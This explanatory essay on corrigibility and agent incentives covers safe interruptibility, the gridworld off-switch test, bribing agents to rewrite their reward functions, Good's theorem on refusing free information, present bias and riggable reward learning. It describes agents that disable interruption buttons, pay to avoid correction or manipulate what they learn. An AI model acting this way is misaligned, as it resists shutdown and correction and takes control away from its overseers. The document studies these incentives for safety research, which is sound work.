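On this board, changing course wastes only a few moves. But if the agent had pushed the rock one square further, to d1, it could never have got the rock out, because there is no square above d1 to push down from and the wall at c1 stops the rock from going left. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to keep its work reversible, because it doesn't expect its goals to change. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage here for agents that learn their reward function and plan for what they may learn, because such agents may be more careful about side effects.

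### Switching the agent off

The idea behind TI-ignoring agents comes from research on a different kind of intervention. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how a person could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. For example, if the agent loses reward whenever an operator presses a red button, it may learn to disable the button. Their solution is to have the agent learn what would be best if nobody were going to interrupt it. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement from an AI safety research institute, describes the work as a new approach to *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct or stop a system.

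*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of this among its small games. The agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its route goes through a narrow corridor, where in half of all runs it must stop for the rest of the run to avoid colliding with workers. The agent can first take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption.

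On DeepMind's map, the direct route takes 8 moves and earns 42 points if nothing stops the agent. If it has to stop, it loses 100 points over a full game, so the direct route is worth −29 on average. The route via the button takes 12 moves and always earns 38. An agent that allows for interruptions will therefore press the button, while one that plans as if they never happen will choose the direct route, because 42 is more than 38, and enter the corridor where people can stop it.

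According to the notes in the code, the test's safety measure has a loophole because it counts only games without an interruption. An agent that somehow knew beforehand which games would be interrupted could press the button in all of them and still get a perfect safety score.

Some ordinary learning methods ignore interruptions without any special design. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* both learn from experience how valuable each action is, and update that value based on what can follow the action. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes. If an operator replaces that action with "stand still", Sarsa's estimate drops and the agent learns to avoid the place, while Q-learning's estimate is still based on the agent walking on. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely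 interruptible too.

Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, meaning it can learn about one way of behaving while following another. Sarsa is *on-policy* because it learns about the behavior it is following. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this distinction doesn't tell designers which methods are safe. They studied a general model in which the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose. One natural extension of Sarsa to this model eventually behaves like Q-learning, even though it is on-policy, while another does not.

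*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, explains that these two versions differ only in a detail of record-keeping. The version of Sarsa that learns from the action the agent chose ignores the off-switch, while the version that learns from the action that replaced it tries to disable the off-switch. A programmer could easily pick the second version without knowing that the choice mattered for safety.

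These proofs concern people overriding an agent's actions, not changing its reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest only that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering.

### An agent that anyone can buy

An agent that lets its user change its goal without being rewarded for it will also let a stranger change it for a very small reward. Suppose that someone offers a TI-ignoring agent one point to open a file that will rewrite its reward function. The agent expects to go on acting as it does now, so it expects to gain a point and lose nothing, and it accepts. Similarly, the ignorant chess program was indifferent to rewriting itself, so any reward would be enough to make it do so. In the 100-step game, a TI-considering agent would need an offer of more than 274 points to step on the user's square, because it expects 181 points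 if it avoids the square and −93 if it steps on it.

Claim 3 does not protect against this. If the stranger gives the point only after seeing that the function has changed, the function is no longer private and the claim doesn't apply. If the stranger gives the point for opening the file, the claim may hold. The agent then has an incentive to get the point and none to rewrite its function, but the function is rewritten anyway.

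This is a serious objection to using TI-ignoring agents wherever outsiders can make them offers. Everitt and colleagues accept the underlying trade-off, though they describe it in terms of accidents. They think the choice depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or for the user to be able to change it. A space probe that nobody can reach for repairs might be better off protecting its goal, but an early version of a household robot probably shouldn't, because its designers expect to have got the goal wrong.

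The user can exploit the same weakness. With the user in the corner, a correction lowered the agent's score by 4 points, so a single bonus of 5 for visiting would have been enough to make the agent go there. Since the agent will let anyone change its goal in exchange for enough reward, its safety depends on who can offer it reward. Locks are more promising here than they were against the standard agent, because a TI-ignoring agent has no motive of its own to break them, though an outsider may be able to give it one by offering a reward.

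Everitt and colleagues also propose a combined design, in which the agent learns its reward function from the user and plans for what it may learn, but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. Such an agent could prepare for a correction before receiving it. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch the learning off and leave an ordinary TI-ignoring agent. The design handles the irreversible rock better than the stranger, who could now offer the agent a point in exchange for a change to the way it learns.

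## Whether to ask a free question before acting

The TI-ignoring agent in the gridworld would not give up four points to have its settings corrected. Refusing advice can be sensible when getting it means losing points. But suppose an agent can learn what it should want before it acts, without losing any points. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing is, on average, at least as good as choosing straight away. Philosophers call this Good's theorem, although Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the idea to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Some of the agents described so far would refuse even free information about what they should want, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail for them.

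### The proof and what it assumes

An agent has to pick one act from a list, and it can first ask a question that has several possible answers. Let P(e) be the probability it gives to the answer e, and let V(a | e) be what it expects to get from act a if e is the answer. The proof then takes four steps:

1. If the agent doesn't ask, it has to use the same act whatever the answer would have been. The value of an act is the sum of P(e) × V(a | e) over all the answers. Let a* be the act with the largest sum.
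2. If the agent asks, it can pick a different act for each answer. The value of asking is the sum of P(e) × the largest V(a | e).
3. The agent can still choose a* after any answer, so the largest V(a | e) is never below V(a* | e).
4. Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over the answers shows that asking is worth at least as much as a*.

Choosing after hearing the answer is, on average, at least as good as choosing without it. The two are equally good only if a*, the best choice on average without the answer, would still be a best choice after every possible answer.

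Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. If a government wants the highest total income, giving each American state the tax system that suits it best can't do worse than using one system for all of them, because everybody lives in exactly one state.

The theorem doesn't promise that asking will turn out well every time. A tip may be unlucky. It also relies on several assumptions, which Skyrms illustrates with people who break them:

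- The answer changes what the agent believes but not what the acts pay. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he makes sure that it is dry by lighting it.
- The agent updates by *conditionalization*. After hearing e, it gives every claim the probability it used to give that claim on the supposition that e was true. A prisoner who expects a brain parasite to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has no reason to observe anything.
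- The later self picks the best act by the same utility function as the present self. A compulsive loser, who updates properly and then picks the worst act, is better off not knowing which one that is.
- The agent is certain beforehand that it will update and choose in this way.

### Three acts and two reward functions

Suppose an agent thinks that two reward functions are equally likely to be right. Act A scores 10 under the first and 0 under the second. Act B scores 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Act C scores 6 under both. The agent's owner knows which function is right and will tell the agent if it asks.

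| How the agent judges its plans | Value of not asking | Value of asking | What it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full belief | 6 | 10 | Up to 4 to be told |
| Frozen average, TI-ignoring | 6 | 6 | Nothing |
| Frozen average, TI-considering | 6 | 5 | Up to 1 not to be told |

Without an answer, all three agents choose C, because A and B are worth only 5 each on average. They disagree about what an answer would do.

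The agent that uses its full belief expects 10 from asking. It will choose A if the owner names the first function and B if the owner names the second, and in either case its choice will be worth 10.

An agent with a frozen average keeps scoring A and B at 5, even in the futures where it has learned which of them is right. If it is TI-ignoring, it also expects to keep choosing by that average, so it predicts that it will pick C whatever the owner says. The answer therefore seems useless but harmless to the agent. If the owner volunteers it, the agent's reward estimate changes, and it picks the right act and gets 10. So the agent benefits from being told but won't give up any reward to find out. *Learning values versus indifference*, a post on AI control, makes the same criticism of agents designed to accept changes to their values without objecting, which are just as indifferent to learning.

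The TI-considering agent foresees that an answer will make it choose A or B. By its frozen average, that choice loses 1 point, so it would give up to 1 point to avoid learning the answer. If it succeeds, it gets 6, minus whatever it gave up, when it could have had 10.

The reluctance therefore comes from freezing the average and correctly predicting that the later self won't use it. Relying on present beliefs doesn't cause it, since the agent in the top row also relies only on those. That agent expects to respond to each answer in the way it already thinks would be right given that answer, so its present and later selves share one utility function and the theorem applies. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) suggests reading the theorem as "A Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself". The TI-considering agent with a frozen average lacks this trust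 and sees its informed self as a mild case of the compulsive loser, who takes 5 when 6 is available.

The contrast is sharper if the owner is sometimes wrong. Suppose the owner names the right function with probability q. An agent with the full belief then values the recommended act at 10q, and follows the advice if that is more than 6, the value of C. Advice that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 8 − 6 = 2 points to it, and advice that is right less than 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing. The TI-considering agent with a frozen average doesn't mind hearing the worthless advice, because its later self would ignore it and pick C. But it will give up points to avoid the owner once the advice is right more than 60 per cent of the time, which is when the advice could help it.

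*Cake, or death!*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same diagnosis with another example. An agent can produce either one cake or three deaths, and it thinks it equally likely that it should get a point per cake or a point per death. By its frozen average, three deaths are worth 1.5, while asking its programmer is worth only 1 because the answer might be "cake", and a cake is worth only 0.5. So it produces the deaths without asking, much as the chess program deleted its ability to learn. By its full belief, asking is worth 2, more than the 1.5 it gets by not asking.

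The post also describes a way for the full belief to go wrong. The agent works out that the programmer would say "cake", but it is designed to change its opinion about the right goal only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will make a cake worth 1. If it doesn't, it can produce three deaths that it still values at 1.5. So it doesn't ask, just as a child might avoid asking a parent whose answer it can predict. Good's theorem doesn't cover this agent, because the value of death depends on whether the agent asks. A sensible belief would have moved towards cake as soon as the agent could predict the answer.

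If the agent's belief is well designed, the theorem may also support asking questions that nobody else can answer. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a parallel result for an agent that refines its own values by thinking about them. Under suitable conditions, this refinement also has positive expected value.

### Exceptions to the theorem

Even an agent that uses its full belief can have good reason to refuse free information if another assumption fails. Schwarz gives four cases in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In the simplest, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography but could first read a summary that names the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so the reader is better off choosing without it. Bradley and Steele had already discussed a similar case in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), and argued that such information isn't free because knowing it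 lowers the value of one option. Schwarz finds a less obvious problem in how the proof represents learning. The reader's enjoyment doesn't depend on who the villain is, so merely supposing that the butler did it leaves the novel as attractive as before. The novel is spoiled because the reader *knows* the butler did it, which the supposition leaves out.

In two of the other cases, somebody has predicted the agent's behavior and set the payoffs accordingly. In one, a gambler has to take a black box or a white box and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the gambler to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The other box is empty. The gambler thinks both predictions equally likely, so without looking, the better choice is the white box, worth $1 on average. After looking, the gambler will be confident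 that the predictor expected it and will take the black box. But looking can't change what is in the boxes, and by the gambler's present beliefs the black box is worth only 50 cents. The harm comes from what the gambler infers from the act of looking, not from learning about the weather.

In the second case, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she thinks the gambler would take without any evidence. If she is right, the gambler will get the dollar by choosing without evidence. Reading a note that names the right box with 90 per cent reliability would lower the expected payoff to 90 cents, because the gambler would follow the note.

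Both of these assume *causal decision theory*, which judges an act by what it would bring about. The remaining case, a version of Newcomb's problem, is a problem for *evidential decision theory*, which judges an act by how good the news of choosing it would be. In Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An evidential decision theorist normally takes only the opaque box, since doing so is a sign that it is full. In this version, the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing. As Skyrms explains, the player knows that after looking, taking both boxes will seem best whatever the opaque box holds. Looking is therefore a sign that the opaque box is empty, so the player refuses to look.

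These three cases are unusual for a person asking an ordinary question, but less so for a program that other people can copy and test before they deal with it. They don't justify the refusal to ask by the agent with the frozen average, because its owner has predicted nothing and the refusal has nothing to do with what asking might reveal about the agent.

### Blurred answers and blurred beliefs

Ahmed and Salow describe a case where nobody has predicted anything and the only problem is imperfect eyesight. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer can judge its direction only to within one step. If the hand points to 53, the observer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. One ticket pays $1 if the number is odd, another pays $1 if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. Before looking, the observer thinks each ticket is 50 per cent likely to win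 and buys neither. After looking, the observer buys the even ticket, which seems to have a 67 per cent chance because two of the three possible numbers are even. It loses, because the hand is at 53. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so an observer who looks always loses 60 cents.

One might object that an observer who has narrowed the hand down to 52, 53 and 54 can work out that it must be at 53. Ahmed and Salow answer that people can't always tell exactly which possibilities their eyes have ruled out. They admit this is disputed, but they need it only to be possible, since "look before you leap" is supposed to be obvious. The proof fails because the possible observations overlap. For example, the hand could be at 52 after either of two different observations. This is like letting some people in the taxation example live in two states at once.

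They offer a safer principle, Conditionality, under which you make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. The observer, for example, could program a computer to read the clock exactly and buy the winning ticket. If the agent with the frozen average could leave similar instructions for each of its owner's two possible answers, it would write "choose C" for both. It would then be indifferent to whether anyone asked, because its objection is to what its later self would do with the answer.

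Attitudes to risk can also make information unwelcome. Ahmed and Salow take an example from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people would rather have $5 million on the numbers 2 to 11 than $1 million on the numbers 1 to 11. But if both options also pay $1 million on every number from 12 to 100, most people switch, because the second option is now a certain million. Suppose they can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, their choice makes no difference. If it isn't, they can't win the added prize, so both versions offer the same choice. They will then choose the same way in both, which goes against their original preference in one version, and in that version they would rather not know. Standard expected-utility theory forbids this combination of preferences. Ahmed and Salow don't decide whether it is irrational, but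 they point out that several rival theories of rational choice allow it.

Bradley and Steele examine agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as single probabilities. Twenty marbles, ten black and ten white, are split evenly between two urns, but nobody knows how the colors are divided. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before learning which urn it is, the agent gives black a probability of exactly one half, because any surplus of black in one urn means an equal shortage in the other, so the bet is worth 1. Once the agent knows the urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3.

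An agent that goes by the worst case would now refuse the bet and get 0. Because it foresees this, it would pay almost 1 not to learn which urn the coin picks. Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to a committee in which one member thinks the first urn is all black and another thinks it is all white. Each would want to know which urn the coin picks if betting alone, but neither trusts the committee to use the information properly. The agent with the frozen average distrusts its later self in much the same way.

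Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, so they prefer a more permissive rule for vague beliefs, which rules out an option only if another is better according to every probability the agent takes seriously. Under this rule, the agent may pay to stay ignorant but never has to. Another solution is to let the agent commit in advance to ignoring the information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can't have negative value for a worst-case agent that may still follow a fixed plan, but it can if the agent must act on the information.

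### An agent that doubts its own judgment

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* keeps precise beliefs and ordinary expected utility and drops only the assumption that agents are certain how they will update. In his example, a fair coin is tossed twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss. She can choose heads or tails, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or not bet. Not betting is best, and the first toss is irrelevant to the second. But she thinks there is some probability ε that seeing heads will convince her that tails is due, in which case she will bet on tails. By her present beliefs that bet is worth −50 cents, so seeing the first toss is worth −ε/2 dollars.

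In a second version the information is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and Ann now thinks that whichever side comes up first has a 2/3 chance of coming up again. After seeing the first toss, she can bet on that side again in one of two ways. A $1 bet at even odds is worth about 33 cents, and a bet that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth −$2. She will take the small bet if she updates properly, but the large one if she becomes overconfident, which has probability ε. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars to her, and she should refuse if ε is more than 1/7.

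Neth suggests this explains why some people avoid medical tests, grade papers without looking at the names or don't check their investments every day. They may expect to give the news more weight than they now think it deserves. Someone who expects to have weak self-control tomorrow may refuse information for a related reason. Ann can have such doubts even if she has always updated correctly, since reasonable people aren't certain that they will always update correctly.

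This is the most serious of the exceptions for an AI agent, because any physical system can malfunction. How much it matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent in the three-act example uses its full belief but assigns probability ε to misunderstanding its owner and doing the opposite of what the answer calls for. Asking is then worth 10(1 − ε), which is more than 6 as long as ε is below 40 per cent. Neth (2025) also criticizes the argument that an AI agent will always defer to people because it is unsure of their preferences. The agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn what they prefer.

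### Paying an agent to find things out

If an agent doesn't value answers, its designers could give it extra reward for getting them. Researchers already encourage learning systems to explore in a similar way, with *intrinsic rewards*, which an agent earns for having certain experiences, whether or not those experiences help with a task.

Suppose the agent in the three-act example gets a bonus of b for each bit of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For the TI-considering agent with the frozen average, asking its owner is then worth 5 + b, so it will ask if b is greater than 1. But if it has time for only one question, it will ask how a hidden coin landed instead, because that earns the same bonus and still lets it choose C, for a total of 6 + b. Raising the bonus doesn't help, since it raises both totals equally. The designers would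 have to reward only information about the goal. An agent with the full belief values the owner's answer at 10 + b and the coin at 6 + b, so it asks its owner with or without a bonus.

A large bonus could also make an agent put too much weight on getting answers. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with an incentive to seek information might forcefully interrogate its user.

Designers also have to decide how to measure information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, an agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or switch on a display that shows random digits and colors for as long as it runs. If the agent is rewarded for observations that are hard to predict, its best policy is to skip the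 inspection and watch the display, even though it can learn nothing from it.

Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs avoids this problem. Viteri and colleagues compare four such rewards, all of which favor inspecting the machine as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The four differ in a second example, which has sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each combination of four bits. The agent can either learn all four bits at once or learn only three, one at a time. Without discounting, the total rewards are as follows.

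| Reward for a change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier: squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger: squared changes in the square roots of probabilities | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute: sizes of the changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

The Hellinger and Absolute rewards favor the agent that learns less. The Absolute reward, which is the easiest to check by hand, is the total change in the worlds' probabilities. Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining worlds. Their probabilities fall by a total of one half and those of the other worlds rise by one half, so the agent earns 1 point per bit, or 3 points for three bits. If it learns everything at once, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and those of the other fifteen fall from 1/16 to 0, so it earns 30/16, or just under 2 points. The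 preference for three bits remains if each step's reward counts for at least 90 per cent as much as the one before.

An agent with the Absolute reward would rather ask its owner three narrow questions than one question that settles everything. Information gain and the Brier reward don't have this fault. Their expected totals without discounting depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and end, so splitting the evidence into small pieces doesn't increase them. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always has a higher expected total under both rewards.

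## A consumer who expects to have less self-control tomorrow

Ann refused to look at the first coin toss because she might draw the wrong conclusion from it. Other people trust themselves to draw the right conclusion and still refuse to look, because they expect to act badly on what they learn. The theory behind this starts with Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which asks whether a person who makes the best spending plan he can will stick to it if nothing unexpected happens. Strotz concluded that such a person generally won't.

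Strotz might look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that reason is as strong in June as in September. But he might also give the champagne less weight in June simply because it is far away. He would give it more weight as the day came closer, so a plan that looked best in June may not look best in September.

A person who discounts the future will still keep to his plans if he discounts at a constant rate, as the chess program did when it multiplied by the same γ at every step. The year 1958 then counts for the same fraction of 1957 whether the person looks ahead from 1956 or from 1957, so he still prefers his old plan when 1957 arrives. Strotz proved that no other way of discounting for distance guarantees this. He supposed that most people start life with a different pattern, which overvalues whatever is nearest, and noted that people often resolve to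 start saving next month. The US Army exploited this pattern by offering volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted.

A person who doesn't notice the problem keeps abandoning his plans, and Strotz calls him a spendthrift. Someone who does notice it has two strategies. One is *precommitment*, removing or penalizing the options that his later self would wrongly take. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson models a consumer who puts money into an asset that takes one period to sell, so he can't use it for an impulse purchase. Laibson suggests that financial innovation may have lowered American savings rates by making such assets easier to cash in.

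The other strategy is *consistent planning*. The person rejects every plan he knows he will abandon and chooses the best one that remains. Strotz thought people would prefer precommitment if they knew the future for certain. In practice, they are also willing to pay to keep their options open, because their tastes and opportunities may change in ways they can't foresee.

### A single extra weight on the present

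Economists now usually describe this problem with a formula from Phelps and Pollak, which O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, use to compare people who foresee their lapses with people who don't. If u₀ is the utility a person gets today, u₁ the utility she gets tomorrow, and so on, she tries to maximize:

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is an ordinary constant discount factor, and β is an extra discount factor applied to everything in the future. Her preferences are consistent over time if β is 1, and she has *present bias* if β is below 1. In the examples below δ is 1, so all discounting comes from β.

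O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine asking people in February whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Nearly everybody would choose the seven hours. On April 1, many would put the work off. With a β of 0.85, the eight hours on April 15 feel like 6.8 on April 1, which is less than the seven hours due that day.

Suppose the job keeps growing by an hour every two weeks until the deadline on the fourth date, when it takes ten hours. A *naive* person believes that her later selves will share her present preferences. She puts the job off on April 1 because eight hours of work two weeks later feels like 6.8, which is less than the seven it would take now, and she expects to do it next time. She makes the same mistake on the next two dates and ends up working ten hours. A *sophisticated* person knows what her later selves will prefer. She foresees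 that she would put the job off on the third date, so on the second date she is choosing between eight hours now and ten at the deadline, which feel like 8.5. She therefore puts the job off once and then does it in eight hours.

Foreseeing a lapse in self-control can also leave a person worse off. In one example, a bottle of wine is worth 4 if its owner drinks it this year, 7 next year and 12 the year after, and he multiplies future pleasure by β = 1/2. A naive owner keeps the bottle because he expects to hold out for the 12, which feels like 6 now. Next year he gives in and gets 7. A sophisticated owner knows he would give in next year, and that 7 feels like only 3.5 now, so he drinks the wine immediately and gets 4. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's general model, sophistication always helps when the cost comes first, but a person can be better off naive when the pleasure comes first.

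### Staying ignorant on purpose

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) added learning to the consumer's problem. Their consumer enjoys a good that affects his future welfare. He doesn't know how large the effect is, but he can gather evidence about it for free. He can't commit to what he will consume or learn later. Carrillo and Mariotti treat his self at each date as a separate player in a game, whose choices depend on its current beliefs about the effect. They show that in some equilibria, a self with certain beliefs stops gathering the free evidence, which they call *strategic ignorance*.

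A small example shows why someone would do this. Tomorrow, a consumer can have a pleasure worth 1 that will do harm later. The harm is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3, and β is 1/2. Today, the consumer discounts both the pleasure and the harm by β, because both lie in the future. Tomorrow, the consumer will discount only the harm.

| What the consumer has learned | Value of consuming, judged today | Value of consuming, judged tomorrow | What he does tomorrow |
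|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (expected harm 2.25) | −0.625 | −0.125 | Abstains |
| The harm is 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | Consumes |
| The harm is 3 | −1 | −0.5 | Abstains |

If he learns nothing, he abstains and gets 0. If he finds out, there is a 50 per cent chance that the answer will be 1.5 and he will consume, which he values today at −0.25. The free information is therefore worth −0.125 to him today, and he would give up as much as 0.125 to avoid it.

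The consumer updates his beliefs correctly, and the answer doesn't change the pleasure or the harm. But Good's theorem assumes that the later self chooses by the same utility function as the present one, and that assumption fails here. After hearing "1.5", tomorrow's self could still abstain, but it ranks consuming first, while today's self ranks it last. If today's self could fix a response to each answer in advance, it would choose to abstain in both cases, and the information would be worth 0.

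Refusing to ask today achieves nothing if the consumer can still ask tomorrow. Judged by its own weights, tomorrow's self gains 0.125 on average from the answer, so it has a reason to ask. Roy-Chowdhury (2023) found in *Temptation to Consume Information* that about half of people feel tempted by information they don't want to see, so staying ignorant may take self-control too.

Ignorance can last, though, if the same choice comes up every day with the same unknown harm and no known last day. A self that learns the harm is 1.5 gains 0.25 by consuming but loses 0.25 for every later day on which a successor consumes too. If its successors will stay ignorant unless it looks, it does better not to look. If they will look anyway, its own ignorance can't keep them from learning, so it looks too. Both patterns can therefore be equilibria. (With a known last day, the final self has no successors to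 protect and will look, so the self before it will look too, and so on back to the first.) Carrillo and Mariotti prove that in their model every self, not just today's, is better off in the equilibria with strategic ignorance than in the one where every self learns everything.

### Telling the consumer only part of the truth

A consumer can also have partial information. In *Information Nudges and Self-Control*, Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022) start from Carrillo and Mariotti's basic model and ask what a well-meaning adviser who knows the risk should reveal. To adapt the example, suppose a third of products do harm of 0.5, a third 1.5 and a third 3. Tomorrow's self will consume if it expects harm below 2, but today's self wants it to consume only if the harm is below 1.

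| What the label reveals | When tomorrow's self consumes | Value judged today |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | −0.33 |
| The exact harm | If it is 0.5 or 1.5 | 0 |
| Only whether the harm is above 1 | If it is 0.5 | 0.08 |

The vague warning works best because it hides that some of the products it covers do harm of only 1.5. Mariotti and colleagues prove that some single-cutoff warning of this kind is always at least as good for the consumer's first self as any other honest message.

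The warning has limited power because the consumer understands how it works. If the worst harm were 2.25 instead of 3, the average harm of products with a warning would be 1.875, and tomorrow's self would ignore the label. To keep the warning credible, the adviser would have to leave it off at least half of the products with a harm of 1.5, and people would consume those. Mariotti and colleagues see the same logic in alcohol warnings for pregnant women, which leave out many other people who should drink less. They add that a lobbyist could increase sales with a similar label by choosing a different cutoff, and that a policymaker who overlooked self-control problems might mistake that label for a health measure.

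### What people do in experiments

Huck, Szech and Wenner (2025), in *More effort with less pay*, tested the self-control explanation against a rival one, that people avoid information to stay optimistic. Participants in Berlin had an hour to type strings of 60 characters backwards. Their pay rate was either €1 or €0.10 per correct string, with equal probability. In one group, 95 people could choose whether to learn their rate before starting, and 30 declined. Those who declined completed 30 strings on average, compared with 21.31 for those who learned their rate.

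Not knowing their rate seems to have made people work harder. In two other groups, which had no choice about whether to learn it, the people who didn't know their rate completed 28.02 strings on average, compared with 23.44 for those who did. Because these people couldn't choose, the difference doesn't seem to come from harder workers being more likely to decline to learn their rate.

Both explanations predict this. If self-control is the problem, news of a low rate could destroy a person's motivation, just as news of a lower harm weakens the consumer's resolve. Someone who avoids the news can keep working for the average rate of €0.55. But if this explanation is right, people who don't know their rate should do no better than people who know it is €0.55. Huck and colleagues found that they did do better. Those who didn't know their rate, by choice or otherwise, averaged 28.78 strings, while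 a group with a fixed rate of €0.55 averaged 24.66. Another group, with a fixed rate of €0.80, averaged 27.87, so the people who didn't know their rate worked about as hard as if they expected €0.80.

This is good evidence that self-control was not the main reason people stayed ignorant in that task. It is weaker evidence about smoking or drinking, where the harm comes years later. The 30 participants who declined to look also gave mixed reasons. Seven said they wanted to protect their motivation from bad news, and eight said they wanted to avoid stress.

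*Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals, which offer an obvious pleasure but a hidden number of calories. Although the calorie information was free, 58 per cent of participants ignored it, which led those at risk to consume significantly more calories. The paper attributes this to present bias and a wish to avoid guilt. This is nearly the reverse of Carrillo and Mariotti's idea, because their consumer stays ignorant in order to abstain, while these diners used ignorance as an excuse to indulge. Avoiding information therefore doesn't by itself show that a person is trying to restrain a later self.

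### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

A naive consumer predicts tomorrow's choice from today's weights, much as a TI-ignoring agent predicts its later actions from today's reward function. In the example with harms of 1.5 and 3, he expects to abstain whichever harm he is told, so he is willing to listen, but he then consumes if the harm is 1.5. A sophisticated consumer foresees this and would give something up to avoid learning the harm, like the TI-considering agent with the frozen average. That agent also plans like Strotz's consistent planner.

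The AI agent stopped avoiding the answer when it used its full belief instead of the frozen average. The same change doesn't help the consumer, because he already uses his full belief. Today's self and tomorrow's self agree about the size of the pleasure, the size of the harm and what each piece of evidence means. They disagree only about how much a later harm should count when the pleasure is within reach, and learning more about the harm can't settle that.

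Deciding which self's preferences should prevail is also harder here than in the gridworld, where the user's wishes were the standard and the TI-considering agent was protecting a mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin generally favor a person's "long-run perspective", meaning what she would now wish for her future behavior if fully informed, but they admit that comparing selves this way is problematic in principle. Strotz was more doubtful. He compared a person to a family of brothers in which, each year, the oldest divides the income from an estate and then dies, and the next takes over. An outsider has no obvious reason to prefer one brother's division to another's.

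He suggested trusting people to divide their resources among future dates, provided that none of those dates is close. For example, a person can sensibly decide today how much to save each year, starting two years from now. This rule falls between always and never judging plans by present preferences, and it makes sense for a consumer whose bias affects only the near future. It would not help the gridworld agent, because its reversed settings are as wrong about the hundredth step as about the second.

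## A child who asks its parents which career to pursue

Several of the agents described so far refused to learn because they judged the future by the goals they started with. A designer might instead have the agent judge each possible future by the reward function it will have learned by the end. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent can refuse to learn too. It may also push its learning towards whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

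The example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child doesn't know which career it should want, so it asks a parent. The parent always gives a definite answer, which the child takes as final. Rewards come more easily in banking, so the child gets 10 if it ends up with the banker's reward function and 1 if it ends up with the doctor's. In the simplest version, the child asks only one parent and asks only once.

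The child chooses the policy that makes this sum largest:

Σ P(h | policy) × [P(banker | h) × R_banker(h) + P(doctor | h) × R_doctor(h)]

The sum runs over all complete histories h, each of which includes what the parent said. P(banker | h) is the probability, given that history, that the banker's reward function is the correct one, and R_banker(h) is the history's score under that function.

The part in brackets has the same form as the sandwich drone's full belief. But the drone's probabilities were beliefs about where the customer was, and looking couldn't change the customer's location. In the child's formula, P(banker | h) can come from any rule the designers choose, including "whatever the parent says is right". If the rule's probabilities aren't estimates of a fact, the child judges each future by the goal it will hold at the end rather than by what it now believes to be right, and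 it prefers to end up with the goal that yields 10.

Armstrong had earlier attributed manipulation to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. The child has no current values to follow but still has a reason to manipulate.

### Three beliefs about the parents

Whether the child can manipulate its learning depends on what it believes its parents will say.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Kind of learning |
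|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable and unriggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

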